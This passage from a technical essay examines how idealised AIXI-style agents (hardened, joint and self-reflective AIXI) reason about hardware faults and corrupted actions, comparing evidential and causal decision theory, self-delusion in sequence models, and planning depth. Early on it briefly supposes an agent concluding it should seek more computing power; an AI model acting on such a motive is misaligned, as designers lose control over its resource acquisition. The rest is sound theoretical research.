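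Suppose the robot used to spend one second on each decision and, since an upgrade, spends ten. On 30 of 200 trips before the upgrade, it chose a long corridor where it would now choose a short one. When it recomputes those 200 choices, it gets "short" every time, but the camera footage shows that it took the long corridor 30 times. To the agent, 15 per cent of its "short" commands seem to have gone wrong, and the problem seems to have stopped on the day of the upgrade. It could conclude that more computing power prevents action corruption and start looking for more.

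Wyeth raises this as a possibility under some approximation schemes, but he couldn't prove it, because the recomputed choices may not stabilize as computing power grows. The conclusion would be partly sensible, since more computing power did improve the robot's decisions, but the agent would explain the improvement incorrectly. Designers might well not want an agent with this motive.

One of Wyeth's readers suggested that losing abilities and gaining them are different problems. An approximation of AIXI can extrapolate from small injuries to large ones, but it can't work out what a version of itself ten times as intelligent would do, let alone one that had improved itself further. Wyeth agreed that gains may be harder to understand, and called it an open problem whether his agent could seek computing power. Wyeth and Hutter similarly leave open how reflective AIXI would treat a chance to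 improve itself, because its theory assumes unlimited computation.

Hardened AIXI learns about its hardware only from the effects of faults. If its computer had never failed, it might never consider that it was running on a computer, even if it saw computers all around it. Wyeth isn't sure of this, and he can't think of a case where it would cause trouble in practice. He also suspects that the agent can't do *anthropic reasoning*, which treats the reasoner's own existence or place in the world as evidence. For example, a person who learned that a laboratory had made a thousand exact copies of her might ask which of them she was likely to be. Wyeth leaves open whether an agent that can't ask this would act badly or would only have an incomplete philosophy.

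## Treating one's own actions as evidence

Hardened AIXI discards its record of past actions and recomputes them. *Joint AIXI*, which Wyeth and Hutter studied in 2025, instead keeps the record and predicts its actions with the same distribution that predicts its percepts. This is the most direct way to embed AIXI in its world. Researchers had mostly assumed that it would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter knew of no solid proof.

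### One distribution for actions and percepts

Joint AIXI reads its history $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$ as a single string and applies Solomonoff's distribution $M$ to it. Written as a mixture, $M$ is a weighted sum of hypotheses $\nu_i$, each of which now predicts the agent's actions as well as its percepts. To predict the percept that follows action $a_t$, the agent conditions on everything up to and including that action:

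$$M(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\sum_i w_i(h_{<t}a_t)\,\nu_i(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t),\qquad w_i(h_{<t}a_t)=w_i\,\frac{\nu_i(h_{<t}a_t)}{M(h_{<t}a_t)}.$$

The probability in the numerator has two parts:

$$\nu_i(h_{<t}a_t)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\nu_i(a_k\mid h_{<k})\;\times\;\prod_{k=1}^{t-1}\nu_i(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k).$$

Hutter's mixture updates its weights with only the second product. In joint AIXI, a hypothesis also gains weight by predicting the agent's actions. The first product runs up to step $t$, so even an action the agent is considering changes its beliefs about the world.

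Suppose the robot cleaner's battery may be failing, and two equally weighted programs describe the possibilities. If the battery is sound, the computer sends "forward" 90 per cent of the time at this spot, and the cleaner picks up dust worth 1 point. If the battery is failing, the computer sends "forward" and "reverse" equally often, and the cleaner picks up nothing. Reversing earns an extra 0.2 points in either case.

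| Command considered | Joint AIXI: probability that the battery is sound | Joint AIXI: expected reward | Hutter's AIXI: probability that the battery is sound | Hutter's AIXI: expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reverse | 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 | 0.17 + 0.2 = 0.37 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 |

Joint AIXI goes forward, because reversing would be evidence that the battery is failing. Hutter's AIXI reverses and collects the extra 0.2 points, since no command can change the battery's state.

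The same update can also be useful. If the cleaner's record contains five "forward" and five "reverse" commands from spots like this one, the failing-battery program assigns them about 165 times the probability that the other program does. Joint AIXI can therefore diagnose the battery from its own erratic commands, whereas naive AIXI would take those commands as given.

Actions carry this information only because a single program can describe both the computer and the brushes. Self-AIXI treats its policy and its environment as independent, so it learns about its policy from its actions but nothing about the battery. Wyeth and Hutter show that a joint distribution built on that assumption, when conditioned on actions, is Hutter's mixture again, up to a constant factor.

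### Evidential and causal decision theory

Philosophers have long disagreed about which of the two calculations in the table is rational. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, describe the dispute with a hidden state $s$ that can influence both the agent's action $a$ and the percept $e$. *Evidential decision theory* uses the action as evidence about the hidden state, while *causal decision theory* does not:

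$$P(e\mid a)=\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s\mid a),\qquad P(e\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s).$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ stands for an intervention, which sets the action from outside and cuts its link to its usual causes. In joint AIXI, the hidden state is the program that generates the history, and the weight $w_i(h_{<t}a_t)$ corresponds to $P(s\mid a)$.

One standard test case involves a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Half of all agents carry it. Carriers pet a kitten 80 per cent of the time, and healthy agents 20 per cent. Petting is worth $1$, and having the parasite is worth $-10$. An evidential agent values petting at $0.8\times(-9)+0.2\times 1=-7$ and refraining at $0.2\times(-10)=-2$, so it refrains. A causal agent values petting at $-4$ and refraining at $-5$, so it pets the kitten. The causal agent does better here, because refraining does not change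 whether an agent has the parasite.

In Newcomb's problem, the evidential agent does better than the causal agent. A transparent box holds \$1,000. An opaque box holds \$1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, an evidential agent expects \$990,000 from the opaque box alone and \$11,000 from both, so it takes only the opaque box. A causal agent that thinks the opaque box equally likely to be full or empty expects \$500,000 from that box alone and \$501,000 from both, so it takes both and usually finds the opaque box empty. Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by how much agents using it win, and conclude that neither evidential nor causal decision theory is the final answer.

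The evidential formula fails if the agent gives one of its actions probability zero, as Emmy did with taking the ten-dollar bill. Everitt and colleagues rule this out by requiring every action to have positive probability. Joint AIXI automatically meets this requirement because $M$ gives every finite string positive probability.

### Evidence from later choices

When an agent makes several decisions in a row, it could also treat its later actions as evidence. Everitt and colleagues found two natural ways to extend the evidential theory. In both, the value of policy $\pi$ after action $a_t$ is

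$$V^{\pi}(h_{<t}a_t)=\sum_{e_t}P(e_t)\,\big[u(e_t)+V^{\pi}(h_{<t}a_te_t)\big],$$

where $u(e_t)$ is the utility of the percept. They differ in $P(e_t)$. The *action-evidential* version conditions on the history and the present action, and the *policy-evidential* version also conditions on everything the agent plans to do later. The causal theory has only one extension, because planned interventions carry no information about the next percept.

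| Agent or theory | Past actions count as evidence | The action under consideration counts | Planned later actions count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutter's AIXI | No | No | No |
| Sequential causal theory | Yes | No | No |
| Action-evidential theory, joint AIXI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Policy-evidential theory | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows differ in a longer version of the parasite problem. The agent can first pay 4 to a doctor who removes any parasite. If it doesn't, it meets a kitten with certainty when healthy but only 20 per cent of the time when infected. Both evidential agents would leave the kitten alone. The action-evidential agent values skipping the doctor at about $-4.3$, so it pays the 4. The policy-evidential agent already counts its plan not to pet a kitten as evidence of good health, so it values skipping the doctor at about $-3.5$ and does so. Since half of all agents are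 infected whatever they plan, the true average value of skipping the doctor and leaving the kitten alone is $-5$.

Joint AIXI avoids this mistake because its prediction of the next percept doesn't depend on its later plans, though Wyeth and Hutter call this "somewhat short-sighted". An agent following the action-evidential theory oddly declines a chance to look into Newcomb's opaque box before choosing. Once it had seen the contents it would take both boxes, so it expects \$501,000 if it looks and \$990,000 if it doesn't.

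### When a model believes its own output

An agent can soundly treat its own action as evidence about a hidden state only if the link between the two holds for that agent. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) showed how this link can fail in sequence models, such as language models. These models learn to predict someone else's behaviour and then act by following their own predictions.

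In their example, a slot machine has five arms. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The model's predictions describe an expert who knows which arm is best, pulls it 60 per cent of the time and pulls each of the others 10 per cent of the time. The model itself doesn't know which arm is best, and gives each a probability of 0.2. Suppose it pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as if the expert had made it, the probability that arm 3 is the best becomes

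$$\frac{0.2\times 0.6\times 0.25}{0.2\times 0.6\times 0.25+0.8\times 0.1\times 0.75}=\frac{1}{3}.$$

After losing, the model is more confident in arm 3 than it was before it pulled. The factors 0.6 and 0.1 cause the error, because they apply only to a choice made with knowledge that the model didn't have. Without them, the probability falls to $0.05/0.65$, or about 0.08.

Ortega and colleagues published three runs of twenty pulls for each method. When the model treated its pulls as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs, and in one of these it pulled that arm nineteen times. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of every run. Three runs are weak evidence, but the calculation explains the difference. They call the error self-delusion and propose learning from the effects of one's own actions but never from the actions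 themselves. Hutter's AIXI already follows this rule.

The remedy is harder to apply to a trained model. During training, an expert has to say what it would have done in the situations that the model's own actions lead to, and recordings of the expert's past behaviour can't supply this in general. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives the example of a stock trader who relies on private information. A model trained on the trader's record without that information learns to predict a profit from any trade it makes. The error matters less when the observations soon reveal the hidden facts.

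*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) bases its embedded agents on the action-evidential theory rather than the causal theory, for two reasons. Treating one's actions as evidence allows forms of cooperation between agents that the causal theory rules out. It also fits current machine-learning models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily support interventions.

An agent with faulty hardware may execute a different action from the one it intended. Treating the intended action as evidence risks self-delusion, because that action is the agent's own choice. The executed action is a physical event, and a mismatch between the two is good evidence of a fault. Hardened AIXI with a camera distinguishes the two because it takes the intended action as an input and sees the executed one in its percepts. Joint AIXI has a single entry per step for both, so it has to treat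 a deliberate choice and a flipped bit in the same way.

### A world that only copies

Joint AIXI also has to learn how its environment responds to its actions. Hutter's mixture has a guarantee for this, since it dominates every environment it contains. Wyeth and Hutter asked whether the joint mixture

$$\xi^{J}(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\prod_{k=1}^{t}M(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k)$$

comes with a similar guarantee.

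The joint mixture does not dominate Hutter's mixture, even in an environment that only copies the agent's actions. In this environment, the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and each percept is a reward equal to the action just taken. Hutter's mixture contains this environment, so the probability it gives to the sequence of copied percepts never falls below some fixed positive number. For the joint mixture, there are action sequences along which the probability of the next copied percept falls below some fixed level less than 1 infinitely often. If that level were 0.9, the product of these probabilities after $k$ such drops would be at most $0.9^k$, which tends to zero.

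Wyeth and Hutter took this result from work on a different problem. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, studied strings in which every even bit repeats the odd bit before it, while the odd bits can be anything. Although this pattern is simple, the probability $M$ assigns to the correct even bit can fail to converge to 1. The motivating example was classification, where images arrive in no computable order but a simple rule determines each label from its image. Wyeth and Hutter replaced the images with actions and the labels with percepts.

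The trouble comes from programs that print something and then print no more. For any number $n$, we can build a string $z$ bit by bit. We approximate $M$ from below until one of the two possible continuations of $z$ has a probability above $2^{-n}$, then append the *other* bit. Each step abandons more than $2^{-n}$ of probability, so we must stop adding bits within $2^n$ steps, and the two continuations of the final $z$ together have a probability of at most $2^{1-n}$. But $z$ itself is relatively probable, because a program needs only $n$ to build it, and specifying $n$ takes about $2\log_2 n$ bits. Leaving constant factors aside, when $n=20$, $z$ has a probability of about 1/400 and its continuations have at most 1/524,288 between them, so $M$ gives the string a more than 99.9 per cent chance of ending at $z$.

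Lattimore and colleagues join strings of this kind and then double every bit. Along the resulting sequence, the probability of the correct copy repeatedly falls short of 1 but never drops below a fixed positive level. The missing probability belongs to programs that print nothing more, so $M$ repeatedly assigns probability to no further percept coming. Martin and colleagues interpret missing probability as the probability of death. Under that interpretation, joint AIXI would repeatedly assign probability to its own imminent death, in a world that only copies its actions.

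The failure may depend on the choice of universal distribution. Lattimore and colleagues state that their results hold for any universal computer. However, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) use a broader definition of a universal distribution in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, and think the failure occurs for some of these distributions but not others.

### Rescaling the predictions

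The obvious repair is to rescale the predictions at each step so that they add up to 1:

$$\hat M(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\frac{M(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)}{\sum_{e}M(e\mid h_{<t}a_t)}.$$

With this change, joint AIXI's mixture learns every deterministic environment in Hutter's class that keeps producing percepts. The probability it assigns to the correct next percept converges to 1, whatever actions the agent takes.

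This too follows from a theorem by Lattimore and colleagues. Suppose a computable rule fixes certain bits of a string, and consider the programs that print the string correctly up to one of those bits and then get that bit wrong. Because the rule is computable, we can detect the mistake and cut each program off there. The programs then describe finite strings that end at a known place, and they have little weight compared with all the programs whose output begins with the correct string. As the string grows, the ratio of the two weights tends to zero, so the rescaled probability of a wrong bit does too.

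For the last step, Lattimore and colleagues relied on an unpublished theorem they had received privately. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public proof of it, but they have since proved a stronger result by another route. They show that the sum of the squared errors on the fixed bits is finite, with a bound that grows exponentially with the length of the program for the rule. The errors therefore tend to zero, and the positive result no longer depends on the unpublished theorem.

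They also found a limit to how fast the errors shrink. For some rules, even a classifier that always answers 0, the plain sum of the errors has no upper bound and can reach the order of $\log N/(\log\log N)^2$ over $N$ predictions. If this result carries over to an agent's actions and percepts, rescaling doesn't restore dominance, because errors with an unbounded sum make the product of the probabilities arbitrarily small. Bauwens and Kuznetsov note that the kind of mixture used in reinforcement learning, which takes its inputs as given, keeps the sum below a constant.

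The positive result covers only deterministic environments, which exclude a worn motor that fails at random one time in ten. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to such cases. The question remains open for ordinary Solomonoff prediction, but Kusum (2026) proves in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that a predictor with a reflective oracle learns random rules of this sort.

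Wyeth and Hutter mention another mixture that they find arguably more natural. It turns each joint hypothesis into an environment before adding the hypotheses up, then updates their weights only by how well they predict percepts. One of the hypotheses is $M$ itself, so the new mixture dominates joint AIXI's. Another pairs Hutter's mixture with a fixed computable policy, so the new mixture dominates Hutter's too. It therefore contains both evidential and causal hypotheses. This small change provides the guarantee that joint AIXI lacks, though Wyeth and Hutter do not analyse how an agent with this mixture would behave.

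### Why the actions come from an adversary

The negative result is about a predictor and allows any actions, including ones an adversary might choose to make its predictions fail. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and has no incentive to undermine its own predictions. Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst case because they have no useful guarantee about what joint AIXI does. Its policy, like AIXI's, is harder to compute than the hypotheses in its mixture, so $M$ is not guaranteed to learn the process that generates its histories. With a reflective oracle, the policy would be in the class, and the worst-case assumption would be unnecessary.

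Nobody has shown that joint AIXI would ever produce a harmful sequence of actions, and in the copying world there is some reason to doubt that it would. The reward there equals the action, so the best policy is to choose 1 every time, and the history 1, 1, 1, 1, … is easy to predict. Every sequence with only finitely many 0s is computable, and a harmful sequence can't be, so joint AIXI would have to choose 0 infinitely often to produce one, losing a point each time. This would be strange, but no theorem rules it out.

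Joint AIXI has not been proven to do well either. To compare it with AIXI, Wyeth and Hutter would like to prove that its predictions converge quickly in every environment in Hutter's class, at least along the actions it actually takes, but they have not done so. They also conjecture that Hutter's mixture does not dominate the joint mixture, because actions sometimes carry useful information about the world, as in the failing battery example.

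### Full control over later actions

Even if joint AIXI learned perfectly, it would not plan for its own mistakes. Wyeth and Hutter define it as the best policy under its mixture, so it plans with AIXI's formula, with $\xi^{J}$ in place of $\xi$. $M$ assigns a probability to each later action, $M(a_k\mid h_{<k})$, but the formula maximizes over those actions instead of weighting them by probability. The probability affects only the weights of the hypotheses that predict percepts.

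In the example of the cleaner in the doorway, suppose a long record of erratic commands has taught joint AIXI that the probability $q$ of later sending the better command is only 0.5, and that its later command carries no further evidence about the dust. It should then reverse, as Self-AIXI did with the same $q$. But its formula still sets $q=1$, so joint AIXI goes forward. For the same reason, it would return to the radioactive room even while predicting that its computer will often execute "halt" there.

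Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the environment may modify an agent's algorithm, so that it takes actions it did not plan. But each value function in their sequential theories also assumes that the agent will follow its policy at every later step. The cleaner could use what it has learned about $q$ only if the formula averaged over its later commands, weighted by the probabilities that $M$ gives them, instead of taking a maximum.

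## Planning one step at a time without assuming future control

In July 2025 Wyeth described an agent whose formula does average over its later commands. He called it *self-reflective AIXI* because it combines the self-prediction of Self-AIXI with the oracle of reflective AIXI. Like joint AIXI, it has a single distribution over actions and percepts, but it chooses only its present action and predicts the rest.

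### One choice now and predictions for the rest

Joint AIXI uses Solomonoff's distribution $M$. Self-reflective AIXI uses $M^O$, the corresponding mixture over all joint histories that programs with a reflective oracle $O$ can generate. It values an action by the discounted reward it expects after conditioning on that action, and picks the action with the highest value:

$$Q(h_{<t},a_t)=\mathbb{E}_{M^O}\Big[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma_i r_i\;\Big|\;h_{<t}a_t\Big],\qquad \pi_S(h_{<t})\in\arg\max_{a_t}Q(h_{<t},a_t).$$

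Here $\gamma_i$ is the discount on the reward at step $i$. Writing out one more step shows how the agent treats its later actions:

$$Q(h_{<t},a_t)=\sum_{e_t}M^O(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)\Big[\gamma_t r_t+\sum_{a_{t+1}}M^O(a_{t+1}\mid h_{1:t})\,Q(h_{1:t},a_{t+1})\Big].$$

Joint AIXI would have a maximum in place of the inner sum. Wyeth thinks an agent uncertain about its future actions should naturally plan only one step ahead. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the agent applies action-evidential theory to one choice at a time.

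The oracle also removes joint AIXI's difficulty in learning to predict itself, because a program with the oracle can compute $\pi_S$, so the mixture contains it. The usual convergence results for Bayesian predictors then cover the agent's actions as well as its percepts. This doesn't require the outside world to use an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues expect such results to hold in any true environment in the class.

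Like joint AIXI, this agent never faces Emmy's division of zero by zero, but it may come close. If it read its own source code, it could become almost certain of its next choice and give the alternative a probability of, say, one in a million. The alternative's value would then depend on the unusual hypotheses that still allowed it, perhaps ones in which the hardware had failed. Wyeth leaves open what the agent would do and says the problem still lacks a precise statement.

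### Back to the radioactive room

The robot can take a detour worth 0.8 or enter the radioactive room, where "work" is worth 1 and "halt" is worth 0. After ten forced visits, its record contains six "work" commands and four "halt" commands, although it intended "work" every time.

Naive AIXI goes back in. Self-reflective AIXI has the same record but also has to predict the commands. The first "halt" eliminates every hypothesis in which its computer always executes "work" in this room, and the rest of the record favours a probability of about 0.6. Entering is therefore worth

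$$0.6\times 1+0.4\times 0=0.6,$$

and the robot takes the detour. It doesn't recompute its past choices or need to know what went wrong. It would make the same prediction if the cause were a worn chip.

An upgrade should confuse self-reflective AIXI less than it confuses hardened AIXI, which judges its old choices by its new standards. Self-reflective AIXI can accept that its computer used to choose the long corridor and now chooses the short one, without concluding that something corrupted the earlier commands.

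However, it still assumes that its current action will be executed. Once inside the room, the robot values "work" at 1 instead of 0.6 because it treats the computer as certain to execute that command. This error is harmless when the only alternative is "halt". But if a third command, "sweep", gave a reward of 0.7 and was never changed by radiation, the robot would still select "work" and receive 0.6 on average, whereas hardened AIXI would learn to select "sweep". Langlois and Everitt found the same limitation in Empirical Sarsa.

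### What the agent learns about its faults

Wyeth makes a more general claim about learning under corruption, subject to two conditions. The environment $\mu$, the policy $\pi$ and the corruption function $f$ must all be computable with the oracle. In addition, every action must have at least some fixed probability $\delta>0$ of being the one the agent executes, whatever it intended. Then, along the histories that actually occur,

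$$Q(h_{<t},a_t)\;\to\;Q^{\,f\circ\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t},a_t).$$

The right-hand side is the true value of executing $a_t$ now and following the corrupted policy from then on. If $\pi$ is the agent's own policy $\pi_S$, the agent eventually selects actions whose value, measured this way, is within any chosen margin of the best action's value.

The first condition ensures that the mixture contains the process that produces the agent's history, including its faults. The second matters because the agent has to evaluate actions it rarely takes. To predict what follows an action, it divides the joint probability of the action and the outcome by the probability of the action, so errors grow when the action is improbable. If the joint probability is off by 0.001 and the action has probability 0.01, the prediction can be off by about 0.1. A minimum probability $\delta$ limits this magnification to $1/\delta$.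 Wyeth concedes that by assuming this minimum he is "smuggling in a free exploration rate".

The radioactive room does not meet the second condition, because nothing ever overrides the robot's choice of the detour. The robot learned about the room only because rubble had forced it inside. If engineers later installed lead shielding, the robot might never find out, like hardened AIXI in the same position. A fault that sent it into the room on one trip in a hundred would let it discover the shielding, but would also keep sending it into rooms that were still dangerous.

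Wyeth also describes a simpler world with two kinds of corruption. In "out-of-control" situations, the executed action does not depend on the intended one, so every choice is equally good. In "noisy" situations, each of the other actions has the same small probability $\delta$ of replacing the intended one. With $n$ actions, intending $a$ is worth

$$(1-(n-1)\delta)\,Q(a)+\delta\sum_{b\neq a}Q(b)\;=\;(1-n\delta)\,Q(a)+\delta\sum_{b}Q(b).$$

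The last sum is the same for every choice, so as long as $\delta<1/n$, the best action to execute is also the best one to intend, and the blind spot at the present step causes no loss. This result does not cover the "sweep" example, because radiation affects some commands more than others.

### Swapped commands

A wiring error that always swaps "left" and "right" is harder for self-reflective AIXI than random noise. Suppose again that only moving right brings reward. Hardened AIXI learns to intend "left". Self-reflective AIXI's record of executed commands contains only "left" and no reward. Once it believes that executing "right" would bring reward, it selects "right" and moves left every time.

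The agent can even learn to predict this correctly, and after a hundred such steps it should be nearly certain that its next executed command will be "left". But it still selects "right", because it compares its present options by assuming that it executes each one in turn, regardless of how likely it is to do so.

Wyeth considers this "a fairly reasonable answer". In his view, a decision theory should specify which action an agent wants to take if it has control, and $\pi_S$ gives the result the agent wants after corruption. That would be enough if another component turned wanted results into commands and recalibrated itself when they failed. Someone putting on glasses that reverse left and right still knows where she wants her hand to go, and her movements adapt with practice. But Wyeth's agent has no such component. On the same hardware, hardened AIXI gets the full reward and self-reflective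 AIXI gets nothing, so the defence seems to set too narrow a standard for an agent that has to act.

The swap also shows that an agent can act badly even when its values converge to the truth. Suppose the wiring swaps left and right 99 per cent of the time. Every action then has a probability of at least 1 per cent, so both of Wyeth's conditions hold. The agent's values converge, and it selects "right", which is the best action to execute, but it goes left on 99 steps out of 100. Wyeth acknowledges that the policy we care about is technically the corrupted one.

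The remedy for Q-learning, recording the command that the processor selected, would work here too. The agent would learn that selecting "left" is rewarding. It would still avoid the radioactive room, because selecting "work" there would yield an average reward of only 0.6, and it would prefer "sweep" if it had to go in.

### Sink or swim

An agent that can doubt its later actions for good reason can also doubt them for no reason. Wyeth illustrates this with a case suggested by a researcher who writes as Diffractor. An agent on an island would like to reach another island, and it is an excellent swimmer. Once in the water, though, it could also choose to sink and drown. Let staying be worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0, and let $s$ be the probability the agent gives to swimming if it jumps. Then

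$$Q(\text{jump})=s\times 1+(1-s)\times 0=s,$$

so it jumps only if $s$ is above 0.5. AIXI would take the larger of 1 and 0 as the value of being in the water, and would jump.

Suppose $s=0.4$. The agent stays and earns 0.5, although it would have swum and earned 1 if it had jumped. Because it never jumps, it never observes what it does in the water, so its estimate may never improve. Experience elsewhere could help, because if the agent has a long record of doing what it judged best, a program in which it always does so may be simpler than one with an exception for water. But no theorem guarantees that $s$ will end up above 0.5.

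Wyeth finds this failure more jarring than AIXI's reluctance to test imagined traps, because the swimmer's designers could have made it trust itself by having it plan ahead. But then it could not have reasoned about action corruption. He suspects there are "inherent tradeoffs". If cold water did disable the agent's limbs 60 per cent of the time, the same value of $s$ would be accurate and staying would be the right choice.

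### Planning a few steps further

One compromise is to let the agent choose its next $k$ actions and predict only those after them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* studies such agents, and self-reflective AIXI corresponds to $k=1$. Two steps are enough to reverse the decision in both examples:

| Planning depth | Value of entering the room | Choice, with a detour worth 0.8 | Value of jumping, with $s=0.4$ | Choice, with staying worth 0.5 |
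|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.6 | Detour (correct) | 0.4 | Stay (mistaken) |
| Two steps | max(1, 0) = 1 | Enter (mistaken) | max(1, 0) = 1 | Jump (correct) |

The second maximum makes the agent assume that it will control its future actions, both in the room and in the water. Hardened AIXI gets both cases right if no fault has damaged its recomputation.

No fixed planning depth removes the swimmer's problem in general. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that for every $k$ there are a computable environment and a universal prior for which the $k$-step planner never approaches the best response to its own beliefs. In the proof's example, the agent can go "up" or "down". With $k=1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, going up gives a reward of 0.85 per step as long as the agent has never gone down. Going down gives 0 the first time and 1 on each consecutive repetition. If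 values are scaled so that a constant reward of 1 has value 1, going down forever has value 0.9 and going up forever has value 0.85.

The prior makes the agent almost certain that it will go up at the next step, even if it goes down now. On that assumption, going down is worth at most $0.9^2=0.81$, so the agent goes up. It does the same at every later step and earns 0.85 per step, while the better policy soon earns 1. The agent's beliefs about the environment are almost exactly right, but it is wrong about what it would do after going down, and it never corrects this mistake because it never goes down.

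The proof depends on a specially built universal computer, as in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, so it doesn't show that the failure is common. The result applies to both Self-AIXI and agents with joint beliefs, uses the ordinary universal class of hypotheses, and holds with any oracle or none. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* presents it as a refutation of Catt and colleagues' conjecture about their "sensible off-policy" condition.

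It also shows that if agents' planning depth grows without limit and their errors in computing values shrink to zero, a group of them approaches an equilibrium in which each responds almost optimally to its own beliefs. This requires no off-policy condition. But each agent assumes it will control its actions at every added step, so a robot with a record of executed commands would go back into the radioactive room.

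### Professor Procrastinate and Strotz's planners

Wyeth and colleagues suggest that people are in a similar position to Self-AIXI, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will follow. Philosophers have debated what someone in this position ought to do. In *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter imagine Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a book. He is able to accept and write the review, and this would be the best outcome because he is the best person for the job. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, which would be the worst outcome. If he declined, someone less qualified would write an acceptable review.

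Jackson and Pargetter hold that he ought to decline. They evaluate an option by what would actually happen if the agent took it, including the agent's own later failures, a position called *actualism*. They also hold that he ought to perform the combined act of accepting and writing, even though he ought not to accept. Defenders of the opposing position, *possibilism*, hold that he ought to accept because accepting is part of the best thing he can do. They object that actualism excuses him from a duty because of his own bad habits. Actualists reply that if he accepts, as possibilists advise, nobody will review the book.

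AIXI plans like a possibilist, since it evaluates each action by the best that could follow. Self-reflective AIXI is closer to an actualist, but it relies on what it expects to do, which may differ from what it would do. The swimmer would swim, so an actualist who knew this would tell it to jump. Its mistake comes from a false belief about itself rather than from actualism.

The radioactive room also differs from Procrastinate's case in that Procrastinate could write the review if he chose to, whereas the robot cannot prevent radiation from flipping a bit. A possibilist who counts only what an agent is able to do would have no reason to send the robot into the room. AIXI's formula goes further than possibilism here because it treats reliable execution as available when it isn't.

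Economists have studied the same structure in people whose preferences change over time, starting with Robert Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). Suppose someone would rather have \$110 in 31 days than \$100 in 30 days, but on day 30 would rather have the \$100 at once. What economists now call a *naive* planner plans to wait for the \$110 and then takes the \$100. A *sophisticated* planner foresees this and chooses the best plan that she will actually follow. Strotz also discussed binding oneself in advance, for instance by putting the money out of reach. The robot could do something similar by loading its commands into a shielded controller before it enters the room.

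The swimmer has no such conflict of preferences, because it will still want to swim once it is in the water. A sophisticated planner who knew this would conclude that she would swim, and would jump without needing any experience of water. Self-reflective AIXI predicts its later choices by weighing programs, one of which is its own decision rule, rather than by deducing them from its preferences. If that program had nearly all the weight, one might expect the agent to reach the same conclusion.

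### The self-trust theorem and its gap

Wyeth stated a theorem to that effect. Let the true environment $\mu$ be deterministic and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The theorem claims that for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a $\delta>0$ such that if

$$M^O(h)\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\,\mu^{\pi_S}(h)\quad\text{for every history } h,$$

then the expected reward of $\pi_S$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. In words, an agent that is almost certain that it lives in $\mu$ and will keep following its own rule should do almost as well as one that plans its whole future.

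The idea comes from the case of perfect self-knowledge. If the swimmer knows what its rule would select in every situation, including in the water, it knows that it would swim. Jumping is then worth 1, and choosing one step at a time leads to the best plan. The same reasoning works backwards through any number of steps, and reflective AIXI depends on it. Wyeth wanted to extend it to an agent whose self-knowledge is only approximate. He tried to show first that the agent's action values are close to the optimal ones, and then that small errors at each step add up to a small loss overall. This would have required considerable trust, since with a discount factor of 0.9 and an allowed loss of 0.1, his construction needs a $\delta$ of roughly 1 in 100,000.

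Wyeth later added a notice that the theorem is "currently broken". The first part of the proof fails because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it does not take. He writes that he doesn't think the theorem is true as stated.

The assumption concerns the probabilities of whole histories. Suppose two policies both keep the swimmer on the island, but if it were ever in the water, one would swim and the other would sink. The swimmer never enters the water under either policy, so each history has the same probability under both. Near-certainty about the first policy therefore satisfies the same inequality as near-certainty about the second, and implies nothing about what would follow a jump.

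Sink or swim seems to refute the theorem as well as the proof. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.999 to following its own rule and 0.001 to an erratic policy that jumps half the time and then always sinks. If its own rule selects staying, only the erratic policy ever jumps. When the agent considers jumping, it conditions on the jump, which moves all the weight to the erratic policy and makes $s$ equal to 0. Jumping then appears to have no value, so the rule selects staying, as assumed, and the agent loses 0.5. Reducing 0.001 to one in a billion changes nothing. A universal mixture must also contain other hypotheses, but the choice stays the same if their share of the remaining weight is small enough.

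Now suppose instead that the agent's own rule is to jump and then swim. With the same weights, conditioning on the jump gives

$$s=\frac{0.999\times 1}{0.999\times 1+0.001\times 0.5}\approx 0.9995,$$

so the rule does select jumping. Both outcomes confirm themselves. The agent's present and later selves are like two players who do well only if each expects the other to cooperate, and the amount of self-trust does not determine which outcome they reach. This may be why Wyeth suggests that "cooperative oracles", reflective oracles chosen to favour cooperation, could repair the theorem. He has not shown that they do. His notice was still in place in May 2026, and no title among the posts that Wyeth had published by mid-August 2026 announces a repair.

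The second part of the theorem is that the agent stays nearly optimal at all later times if discounting is geometric and exactly one action is best at every step. Ties are excluded because the oracle breaks them at random. Each coin toss can count as evidence against the agent's belief in its own rule, even though that rule predicts the agent's actions best on average. If a rival hypothesis happened to predict ten tosses correctly, its odds relative to that rule would rise by a factor of 1,024.

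A real fault has a much larger effect. A single executed action that the rule would never select refutes the hypothesis that the agent always follows its rule, and weight moves to hypotheses that include faults. Wyeth wants self-trust to work this way, as an initial bias that experience can remove.

### Joint and separate beliefs

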